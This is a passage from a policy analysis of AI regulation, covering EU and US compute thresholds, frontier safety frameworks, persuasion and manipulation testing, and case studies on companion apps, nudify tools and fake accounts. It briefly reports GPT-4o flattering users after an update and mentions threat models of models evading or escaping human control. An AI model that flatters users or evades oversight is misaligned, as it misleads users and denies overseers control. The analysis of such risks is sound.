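The Digital Services Act is stricter, though it covers a different set of companies. Platforms must explain their restrictions clearly, tell users about significant changes, and apply the restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately. If a social network's terms ban sexual images of real people but the company doesn't enforce the ban, the EU can treat that as a breach of the law. A developer that only sells API access probably falls outside these duties, because it doesn't host or spread content for the public.

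In the US, a company that publicly promises to enforce its rules but doesn't may face a claim that it deceived consumers, under the kind of statute that eight states have used to sue OpenAI. OpenAI's contracts require toymakers to comply with COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, and to obtain parents' consent where it applies, so a toymaker that breaks COPPA also breaches its contract.

Legislators can also turn a contract term into a statute. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban sexual images of people who have not consented, and the EU now bans the sale of AI systems made for producing them. A nudify app can avoid a developer's ban by switching to an open-weight model, but the EU ban would still apply. According to toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), California will take the same approach to toys, pausing sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1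 January. If the rule works as described, changing models again will not exempt Kumma from it.

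## Model-level thresholds and what they catch

California's pause on toy sales will apply to Kumma whichever model the bear runs on. A model-level threshold instead places extra duties on a model's developer, whatever products use the model. Lawmakers mostly base these thresholds on training compute, because a developer can calculate it before the model is finished. AI companies' safety policies mostly base them on tested capability, meaning what a model can do when skilled people try to make it do dangerous work.

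### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute from the model's design. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from its error, which gives a rule of thumb:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

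Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

The developer can also calculate the number of operations from the hardware. Suppose 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed but average 40% of that in practice. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, and they pass 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days.

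The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide for both methods. The Commission prefers compute to separate limits on size and data because compute combines both in one figure that developers can easily estimate. It concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and says it may use benchmarks in future.

### What crossing a line triggers

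In the EU, a model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document it for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Commission allows exceptions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose, and a model below the threshold may count if its abilities are unusually broad.

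The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Developers of systemic-risk models must run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, and they lose the exemptions for free open-source models. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply.

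American states have set a compute threshold ten times higher and added a revenue test. In the California, New York and Illinois laws, the revenue test applies only to "large" frontier developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under California's bill, as analyzed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and publish a report on each model it releases. A developer that reaches only the compute threshold must provide a high-level transparency report.

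| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | Published framework; incident reports within 15 days |
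| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million for the full duties | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | Large developers only, for the full duties | Published framework; yearly independent audit from 2028 |

The revenue test exempts a university that rents a lot of computing power for one project. It also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has few customers, which is harder to justify.

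Few makers of companion apps come near these thresholds. A start-up that trained the 8-billion-parameter model above from scratch would have to do basic paperwork in the EU but would have no duties under the three state laws. A start-up that further trained someone else's model of that size would normally have no duties as a model provider in the EU either. The Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that third is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training the model on 50,000 flirtatious conversations of 3,000 tokens each would take about 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, some 33,000 times less, although further training on this scale can change a model's behaviour a good deal.

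The American definitions of harm are narrow as well. The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act set much the same threshold for a catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. A single incident had to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists three routes to such an incident: help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight, and escape from human control. Manipulation is not on the list, and harm that a chatbot does to one person at a time would not count as a single incident.

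### The bills before Congress

Three serious frontier AI bills were under consideration in early December 2026, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let a federal body set bounds on how fast capabilities may grow. It is the only one of these bills with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards and, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent verifiers.

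The original FRONTIER Act combined compute thresholds with financial ones. Its base tier covered every developer that had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with no minimum revenue. A "large" developer also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and had to undergo a yearly audit. A "very large" one had over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and had to give a licensed verifier continuous access to its records. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) estimates that about five companies fall in the top tier and notes that the base tier covers rich laboratories without revenue, which a revenue threshold would miss.

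That version would have overridden state laws on frontier developers' safety frameworks, audits and incident reports. But it would have preserved state laws protecting minors and state rules on how companies deploy and use AI, so New York's companion rules would have survived. None of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

None of these bills is likely to pass soon. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the original bill went to committee on 23 July, and bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January. An earlier proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made Department of Energy testing compulsory above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The White House has moved faster than Congress, and Hashim and colleagues report that its SI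 Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

### Testing a model against a defined level

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around laws that require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. California's law sets no standard for these documents, so in practice the companies decide which capabilities to test and what level of each is too high.

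OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts by defining severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company then works out how a model might contribute to such harm and what capabilities the model would need. For biological weapons, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

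Testers then try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could. They use a version that hardly ever refuses, on its highest settings and with the best available supporting software. They start with automated tests, which for biological weapons cover five stages from idea to release and include practical questions such as how to fix a failed laboratory process. If the model's score passes a preset mark, a group of senior staff can conclude that it has reached the level, or ask for slower studies such as laboratory trials. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The company treats each result as a lower bound, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model.

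Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one. The gap has to be wide enough that neither a model nor an improved version of it can reach the critical level between two full assessments without first triggering the alert. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold.

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by October, so even the highest alert does not necessarily keep a model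 off the market for long.

These frameworks are much less sensitive to changes in behaviour. DeepMind reassesses a new version of a model if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and OpenAI reassesses updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. The update that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 would probably have triggered neither rule, since it made the model flatter people more readily without changing what it could do. OpenAI's framework does respond to some changes in deployment, such as releasing a model's weights or adding a significant new feature.

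Companies can also relax their own thresholds. If a competitor releases a system with dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It can do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. DeepMind also considers what rival models can already do. This makes sense for each company, because withholding a capability that anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody, but it lets the least careful company influence the standard for the rest.

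### OpenAI drops persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion alongside weapons and cyberattacks. It set the Critical level for persuasion at content effective enough to "convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief against their own interest, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The second version, from April 2025, removed the persuasion category. OpenAI now handles persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

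The company's reasons are that harms from persuasion do not fit its definition of severe harm, and that many of them need society-wide solutions, such as the state laws on the origin of AI content that it has supported in Florida and California.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Persuasion does badly on several of these criteria. Propaganda is old, and AI mainly changes its cost and volume. In the UK experiments, more than half of a conversation's effect had worn off a month later, so the harm is usually neither immediate nor permanent, although an election result stands even if voters later change their minds. Difficulty of measurement is a weaker objection, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion with tens of thousands of people, which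 is a more direct test than asking a model questions about laboratory work.

Fortune (2025) reported that some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concern. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to respond to AI persuasion but thinks this doesn't excuse OpenAI from studying it. He objects most to OpenAI leaving persuasion off its list of "research categories", which covers risks the company doesn't yet know how to measure. He also used OpenAI's own model o3 to assess the company's argument, and the output described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

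His complaint about research categories seems right. OpenAI's framework commits it to publishing test results only for the capabilities it tracks, so without a persuasion category the public has no regular measure of whether each new model is more persuasive than the last. The replacement rules otherwise fit the evidence reasonably well, since instructions and conversation affect persuasion more than scale does. But they lose most of their effect once OpenAI releases a model's weights. A persuasion test before each open-weight release would cover that case.

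### DeepMind adds it, and the EU requires it

DeepMind went in the opposite direction five months later. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced a critical level for harmful manipulation, which the company kept in version 3.1, published in April 2026. A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in conversations about high-stakes matters, and this could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm on a severe scale.

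Google DeepMind labels the level exploratory because research on manipulation as a severe risk has only just begun. It recommends the same protection against model theft as for weapons and cyberattacks. It argues against anything more burdensome because manipulation does its damage more slowly and society has ways to defend itself. Much the same facts count against persuasion under OpenAI's criteria, which decide whether the company tracks a risk at all, whereas DeepMind uses them to decide how much security a model needs.

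It is hard to tell when a model would cross DeepMind's threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues' most persuasive setup moved opinion by 15.9 points, which is arguably substantial. Whether that adds harm on a severe scale depends on how many people would talk to the chatbot, about what, and who runs it. The last part of the definition is therefore partly about deployment, and can't be assessed from the model alone. There is also no easy substitute for tests on people, since DeepMind found in its own experiments that counting a model's manipulative techniques did not reliably predict their effect.

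Version 3.1 also introduced "tracked capability levels", which are meant to catch significant harm that falls short of severe. DeepMind set them for weapons and for models that might evade human control, but not for manipulation. A model that could reliably persuade thousands of pensioners to hand over their savings might therefore not reach any level in the framework, though DeepMind has said it may add more levels.

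The EU leaves less to the company's judgement. CSET explains that under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, developers must analyse each systemic risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and repeat the process with further safeguards until it is. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks they must always assess, so OpenAI, which has signed the Code, must assess a capability that it no longer tracks under its own framework. The chapter containing these rules is for the most advanced models, and its chairs give OpenAI's o3 as an example in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. As with the labelling code, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance some other way.

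In its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the Code's references to manipulation and democratic processes but finds them too vague. It objects that the Code mentions specific risks to democracy only under manipulation, in an appendix, and it wants more detail on elections and civic participation. Under such vague wording, a developer could test whether its model wins arguments about tax policy without testing what happens when someone uses it to run 5,000 fake citizens. Even a developer that wanted to test for this would have little chance of reproducing it with the model alone.

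### A small model that matched GPT-4o

None of these duties would have applied to one of the persuasive systems in the UK experiments. It used a model with 8 billion parameters, trained with about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about a thirteenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold. When Hackenburg and colleagues had their reward model choose the small model's replies, it persuaded people about as well as GPT-4o. Training GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the threshold and about 51 times as much as the small model.

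The team estimated that each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 points of persuasion on average. At that rate, a 51-fold increase, or about 1.7 tenfold steps, should have made GPT-4o about 2.7 points more persuasive than the other model. But the reward model added an average of 2.32 points to open-weight models, nearly enough to close that gap.

The comparison overstates what the small model can do alone, because the reward model was a copy of GPT-4o. The system therefore depended on a model well above the EU's threshold, even though the small model wrote every word. An operator without access to such a large model would have to use a weaker reward model, which might choose less well. Training the reward model would also take tens of thousands of conversations with measured results, which are expensive to collect.

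Even so, the rules fit this system badly. The small model's developer would have to give the EU only basic paperwork. The operator who combined the parts would probably have no duties as a model provider, because training a reward model takes far less than a third of GPT-4o's original compute. OpenAI would have duties for GPT-4o, but it would test how persuasive GPT-4o is, not how well it picks another model's best lines. OpenAI's usage policy would be a bigger obstacle, because it bans campaign chatbots and the operator would have to train the reward model on OpenAI's servers.

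Lowering the threshold would not help much. At 7 × 10²³ FLOP, it would cover this model but also many ordinary ones, and developers would have to run manipulation tests on all of them. It would still not address the reward model, which made the difference.

### The case for thresholds

Transformer's late-2024 essay *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* proposes that governments use compute thresholds to decide which models companies must test, and restrict only the models that the tests find dangerous. Very large training runs are expensive, so the thresholds would cover only a handful of companies, which can afford the tests. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would be expensive for start-ups, and most of the models tested could not plausibly have those capabilities.

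The second advantage is that a developer knows a model's compute before release, whereas a government can measure a product's users or actual effects only afterward. The essay dealt with dangers that did not yet exist and predicted that they would appear first in the models with the most compute. That prediction has held up fairly well. The developers that took precautions against biological misuse in 2025 were among the largest, as was the one that warned about critical cyber capabilities in August 2026.

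Early warning matters most when a mistake is permanent. A developer can withdraw a hosted chatbot in an afternoon, and OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update almost that quickly, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If a future model could talk almost anyone into almost anything, only a test before release would prevent its spread. This is the best argument for keeping manipulation in these frameworks, even though today's models are far from that level of persuasion and today's social harms occur without it.

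The essay itself calls compute thresholds poorly suited to urgent problems such as sexual images made without consent, and recommends other approaches. Nudify apps run on models that cost little to train, and a general chatbot far above the threshold may be no more dangerous to a lonely teenager than a small one. A death that follows months of conversation with a companion app is as irreversible as any harm in the frameworks, but thresholds can do little about it because the laws that set them do not require developers to test for that risk.

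The essay also considers a serious objection, that a dangerous model might stay under the line. Some newer models gain much of their ability from extra training by trial and error, or from computing power used while they answer. The essay suggests counting those kinds of compute too, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the line, and admits that this is "a bit of a fudge". The EU takes roughly the second approach with its power to designate smaller models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If more efficient methods let a model trained with 10²⁵ operations do what once took 10²⁶, officials would have had to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

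## Choosing where the duty should fall

Several writers reject the assumption, common in arguments about where to set a compute threshold, that a model's size should decide who has duties. They would instead attach duties to how people use a model, to the product built on it, or to the company behind it. Most of them are writing about catastrophes, so their proposals only partly fit harms involving lonely teenagers or fake accounts.

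### Models or uses

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information needed to distinguish a good use from a bad one. A phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link to a malicious page, which the model has no access to. They would therefore put most defences where the output arrives, as with email scanners. A company that hosts a model can also review the hundreds of requests an account has made, which reveal its purpose far better than a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor would require all hosts of open and closed models to monitor and report misuse. They also want outsiders to lead adversarial testing, because a developer gains little by discovering a misuse it can't prevent.

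Narayanan and Kapoor's argument covers less than the title suggests. It is mainly about people who misuse a model, often without revealing their purpose. They set aside cases where people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice, and say that studying models makes sense there. A man whose chatbot agrees that his neighbours are spying on him is in much the same position. He hides nothing, and the model can use his whole conversation, so developers could have trained it to answer better.

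Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that choosing between them takes case-by-case judgement. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help a legislator choose. A witness before the Canadian parliament (testimony on openparliament.ca) argued more specifically that some extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model, and that regulating a general-purpose system one use at a time will fail because nobody can list all the uses.

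Opponents of model rules often compare AI to ordinary tools. The venture capital firm a16z points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer without regulating how companies make hammers. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), compares a model to a web browser or a word processor, and warns that if its creator were liable for every misuse, only large companies with big legal teams could afford to build one. The comparison works well for fake accounts and badly for companion chatbots, which, unlike hammers, can praise their users' worst ideas. When a chatbot does this, the person it hurts is usually its user, so there may be no offender to punish except the company that supplied it.

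Rules on use can also apply very broadly. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs, banking and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that a company might have needed an assessment to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert.

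Ball had earlier distinguished regulating uses of AI from regulating conduct in Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. The EU bans most AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, although people there routinely infer one another's emotions themselves. Ball would rather enforce general laws against fraud, theft and other wrongs, whatever tool the offender used, and update them where AI creates a new crime. That approach works fairly well for non-consensual sexual images, which the UK has made it a crime to create. It offers little against flattery by AI, because no law forbids a person from constantly agreeing with a friend.

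*Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues that inexperienced teenagers driving small Fiats at 90 mph are more dangerous than someone carefully driving a large pickup truck at 10, though a rule based on weight or horsepower would single out the truck. The paper proposes that developers disclose their training data so that an industry board or a public body could rate each model's suitability for particular uses, much as a board rates video games. Training data would be a poor guide to whether a model flatters users, however. The 2025 update that made GPT-4o sycophantic changed its post-training, so a rating based on pre-training data would have stayed the same.

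### Companies and systems

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than individual models. They doubt that a compute threshold can stay workable, partly because it is unclear whether a developer must count the computing power used to generate artificial training data or for failed training runs. Dozens of small models working together could also be as dangerous as one large model above the threshold. Their sample law would cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced general-purpose AI. A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the rule, but courts already detect such arrangements in banking and labour law, and so few companies spend near that amount that the attempt would be obvious.

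Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal has one feature that suits social harms. It could require a covered company to report regularly on any major new capability or dangerous new propensity in its models, without anyone deciding what counts as a new model. If regulators treated extreme flattery as dangerous, the GPT-4o update would have gone into such a report. But Ball and Ramakrishnan designed the rule for frontier risks, and it would not cover a companion start-up that spends a few million dollars. They also concede they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers.

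Goemans and colleagues would keep model rules and add four more layers.

- System rules would cover products that make a model significantly more capable, such as an advanced coding agent.
- Company rules would cover internal reporting, safety committees and similar procedures.
- Agent rules would limit what software acting by itself can reach, and could give each agent a unique identifier.
- Cloud rules would have companies that rent out computing power check their customers and watch for signs of misuse.

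The system layer would miss most of the products discussed here. A companion app adds a personality and a memory to a model, and neither makes the model better at anything on a list of dangerous capabilities. Goemans and colleagues leave such products to existing law, including product liability and consumer protection. They expect critics to call the other layers premature or unworkable, and admit that company rules can turn into box-ticking and that cloud rules face serious privacy obstacles. They reply that a government that waits for model rules to fail will have no alternative ready when they do.

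### The tools compared

The table lists these proposals and the tools that governments and companies already use. It also includes a requirement, rare in current law, that developers test how their models tend to behave.

| Tool | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | What a regulator must observe | How people evade it | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level threshold | Training compute or a capability test | Developer | Training records, expert tests | Smaller models given more computing power when they answer | Needless tests for a few rich companies, or a dangerous model nobody can recall |
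| Behaviour test | Offering a model or an update | Developer | Replies to long test conversations | Training to the test | A colder model for everyone, or flattery in every product built on it |
| Company rule | Annual spending or revenue | Large developer | Accounts and internal procedures | Splitting the company | Paperwork without benefit, or a harmful small company left out |
| Product design rule | Type of product, age of user | Deployer | Account settings and logs | False ages, offshore apps | An isolated user loses a service, or a child goes unprotected |
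| Disclosure duty | Contact with an AI, or publishing its output | Provider or publisher | Whether the notice or mark is there | Leaving it off | Minor annoyance, or misplaced trust in unlabelled content |
| Platform rule | Number of users, or a new feature | Social network or app store | Test accounts, removal figures | New accounts, smaller sites | Real people lose accounts, or fake ones stay |
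| API terms | Signing up for access | Deployer, with the developer enforcing | Suspension records, if published | Another supplier or an open-weight model | A customer loses its product with no outside appeal |
| Cloud rule | Renting computing power | Hosting company | Customers' identities and usage | Own hardware, a foreign host | Honest customers lose privacy |
| Conduct law | A harmful act | The person who did it | Proof of the act and often of intent | Anonymity, distance | Help arrives after the injury |

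### A campaign chatbot

Suppose a political campaign builds a chatbot that argues for its candidate. A compute threshold might not apply, since a small model can be as persuasive as a much larger one when another model selects its replies. OpenAI's API terms might stop the campaign, but it could switch to a developer that permits honest campaigning. A notice that the user is talking to an AI leaves the choice to the voter, though AI labels on written messages did not make them less persuasive.

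The campaign is easiest to observe when it buys its audience. Researchers paid $3.68 per conversation for adverts on Meta's platforms. At that price, the 420,000 conversations needed to persuade about 21,000 people would cost roughly $1.5 million. Spending on that scale leaves records with the advertising platform and, in many countries, with an election regulator. A legislator could require the campaign to publish the chatbot's instructions and keep the bot open to testers, who could then check the bot's claims. This would be better than banning persuasive chatbots, because a mistaken ban would silence lawful argument during an election, and nobody could undo that damage.

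### A teenager's companion

Suppose a start-up rents a model and sells a companion app to teenagers. The product design rule is the only tool in the table designed to reach the start-up directly, because its conduct is otherwise mostly legal and its compute and spending are too low to meet a threshold. An inspector can register as a 15-year-old and check whether memory and notifications are off. A child can evade the rule by lying about her age or using a website run from abroad. App stores can block some foreign services by refusing apps that have not shown compliance, as China requires.

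Inspecting the settings would not show whether the model encourages a frightened child to trust only the chatbot. The developer's behaviour test covers this gap in the design rule. The start-up can't retrain a model it rents, so it needs the test results before it chooses a supplier.

### An image tool in a social network

With Grok, affiliated companies controlled the model, the image tool and the network that displayed the pictures. Legislators therefore didn't have to work out which company in a long supply chain should bear the duty, and when the duty applied mattered more. A duty to assess the feature before launch, like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, could have prevented the images if X had done the assessment properly and acted on the findings. Any tester with an account can check whether a tool refuses to undress people in photographs. An overly strict refusal does little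 harm, because few users have a legitimate reason to undress a stranger in a photograph.

Conduct law is a second line of defence. xAI has begun to sue users who it says got around Grok's safeguards, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Such suits may deter some people, but in each one xAI must identify a user and prove what they did, whereas Grok produced an estimated three million sexualised images within days.

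### Fake citizens on an open-weight model

A political operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs 5,000 fake accounts avoids the rules in almost every row of the table. No developer can suspend him, and he will leave off any label. A cloud company probably wouldn't notice him. If each account posts ten 60-token replies a day, the model has to write 3 million tokens daily. One rented chip producing 1,000 tokens a second could do that in 50 minutes. Goemans and colleagues doubt that unusual computing patterns would reveal even the large-scale misuse they worry about, and this operation is far smaller.

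The operator still needs accounts and an audience, and the platform controls both. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar result from the technical side. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI at the time of use. Fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Controls on an outside platform can survive the further training that removes controls inside a model. For this case, then, money is better spent on testing platforms with known fake accounts and prosecuting the people who sell them than on any duty for developers. The drawback is that platforms will flag some real people, who need a quick and private way to prove themselves.

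### When retraining works better than either kind of rule

Whether a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions depends most on its trained behaviour. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour was nearly 35 points lower than GPT-4o's. A rule on conversation length would achieve much less. If length affects GPT-4o as it does GPT-5.4, withholding 200 earlier messages would lower GPT-4o's rate by only about 8 points. A compute threshold would also be a poor basis for a rule, since model size explained little of the difference between models in that test.

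Retraining also reaches products that no inspector will visit. If 500 companion apps rent the same model, a better version improves all of them once they switch to it, whereas a design rule requires 500 companies to comply. But Goemans and colleagues warn that when one or a few models dominate, a subtle flaw can also turn up everywhere.

A legislator could require developers to measure how often their models show a short list of behaviours in long conversations, such as endorsing a delusion or siding with a user who is plainly wrong, and to publish the rates for every version they offer, including updates. The duty would apply to any model a developer offers commercially, whatever its training compute. The EU's Code already asks the developers of the most advanced models to examine propensities, but small models should be tested too, since a small Qwen model rarely discouraged self-harm in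 DelusionEval. A public agency could supply the test conversations, so a small developer would pay only to run them.

A system prompt or a user's profile can make some models much more agreeable, so developers should also publish rates for models tested with memory switched on and with instructions like those of a typical companion app. Companies would have a reason to train for the published test, so the agency would need to change the test conversations regularly. It would also have to avoid penalising ordinary tact, or developers might make their models cold to improve their scores.

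Retraining a model does little about fake accounts or campaign chatbots. A polite comment in favour of lower taxes, harmless when one voter asks for help writing it, becomes deceptive when an operator posts 5,000 versions under different names. The model has no access to the other versions when it writes each one.

### Open weights and the number of deployers

Open weights limit nearly every tool that depends on a developer or a host. They also weaken compute thresholds, because an operator can make up for less training by using more computing power when the model answers. Ansari suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in a model that makes many attempts. Existing thresholds don't count the computing power used to answer.

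The limit is less serious for companions than for fake accounts. Most of the conversations in the Stanford chat logs were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts. A start-up that downloads a model inherits its behaviour unless it spends money to change it, so a developer's test before release still protects ordinary users. The test won't stop someone who deliberately removes the safeguards, and the developer can't fix the copies already in use.

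There are so many deployers that even identifying the relevant companies is hard, as Goemans and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator can narrow the search by starting with app stores and hosting companies, which have lists of their customers. A minimum number of users, like the one that triggers a new safety assessment in China, also exempts hobby projects from inspection. But a user count would be a poor trigger for crisis protocols, because a suicidal user is in as much danger on an app with 500 users as on a larger one.

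### Free speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government control of speech, and courts have not settled whether it protects what a chatbot writes. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that it does, and that protecting AI output is better than letting the government decide what AI may produce. In *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, Bhardwaj (2026) wants courts to hold AI companies accountable for real-world harm.

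In May 2025, in a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not prepared at that early stage to treat the company's chatbot output as speech. The parties later settled, so the case won't produce a ruling on appeal. The question has come up again in a suit against OpenAI over a mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow told the court in October that free speech can't shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

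Courts have begun to rule on similar duties for social media. The trade group NetChoice sued New York in November over a law requiring mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) calls the warnings "state-scripted", and Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law* reports that a court has blocked a similar measure in Colorado. A notice that the user is talking to an AI should be easier to defend because it states a fact the company can't seriously dispute. A reminder to take a break is closer to the official advice NetChoice objects to.

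Rules about settings have done better in court. In August 2026 a federal court in San Jose refused to block California's SB 976, which by default limits children's use of personalised feeds to one hour a day. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) describes the decision and strongly criticises it. Two months earlier, a federal appeals court had sided with Ohio over a law restricting minors' use of social media, a result Techdirt also attacks. These cases concern feeds made largely of other people's posts, so they support chatbot rules only indirectly. They still suggest that California's time limits for companion apps are safer in court than New York's ban on chatbots giving children personal opinions, which targets the content of replies.

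Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools shows how drafting can put a popular rule at risk. The law, in effect since 1 August 2026, forbids companies to let users create realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts that the original photograph did not show. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, and in September a district judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. He did not consider whether the law was constitutional. On 2 October an appeals court suspended it while the case continues. Techdirt condemns nudify apps but considers the ban far too broad. A duty to take reasonable safety measures, like the EU's, might be easier to defend, since a company that blocked almost every attempt would not face a huge fine for the one it missed.

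Moving a duty from the product to the model may not avoid a First Amendment challenge. In a separate case against Colorado, xAI argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis (2026). If courts accepted that argument, rules on training would face the same challenge as rules on replies.

### Federal challenges to state law

Most American duties on chatbots come from states, and the federal government has tried to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 led the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations*. The order's reasoning, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*, is that complying with a patchwork of state rules slows innovation more than complying with one national standard.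 An order can't repeal a state law, so the department has to win in court or persuade Congress to act.

Its first formal challenge was to Colorado's law on discrimination by AI systems. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court rules on a request to block it. The department argued that the law treats people differently by race and sex because it exempts AI tools meant to increase diversity. That argument does not apply to a time limit or a crisis protocol for a companion app.

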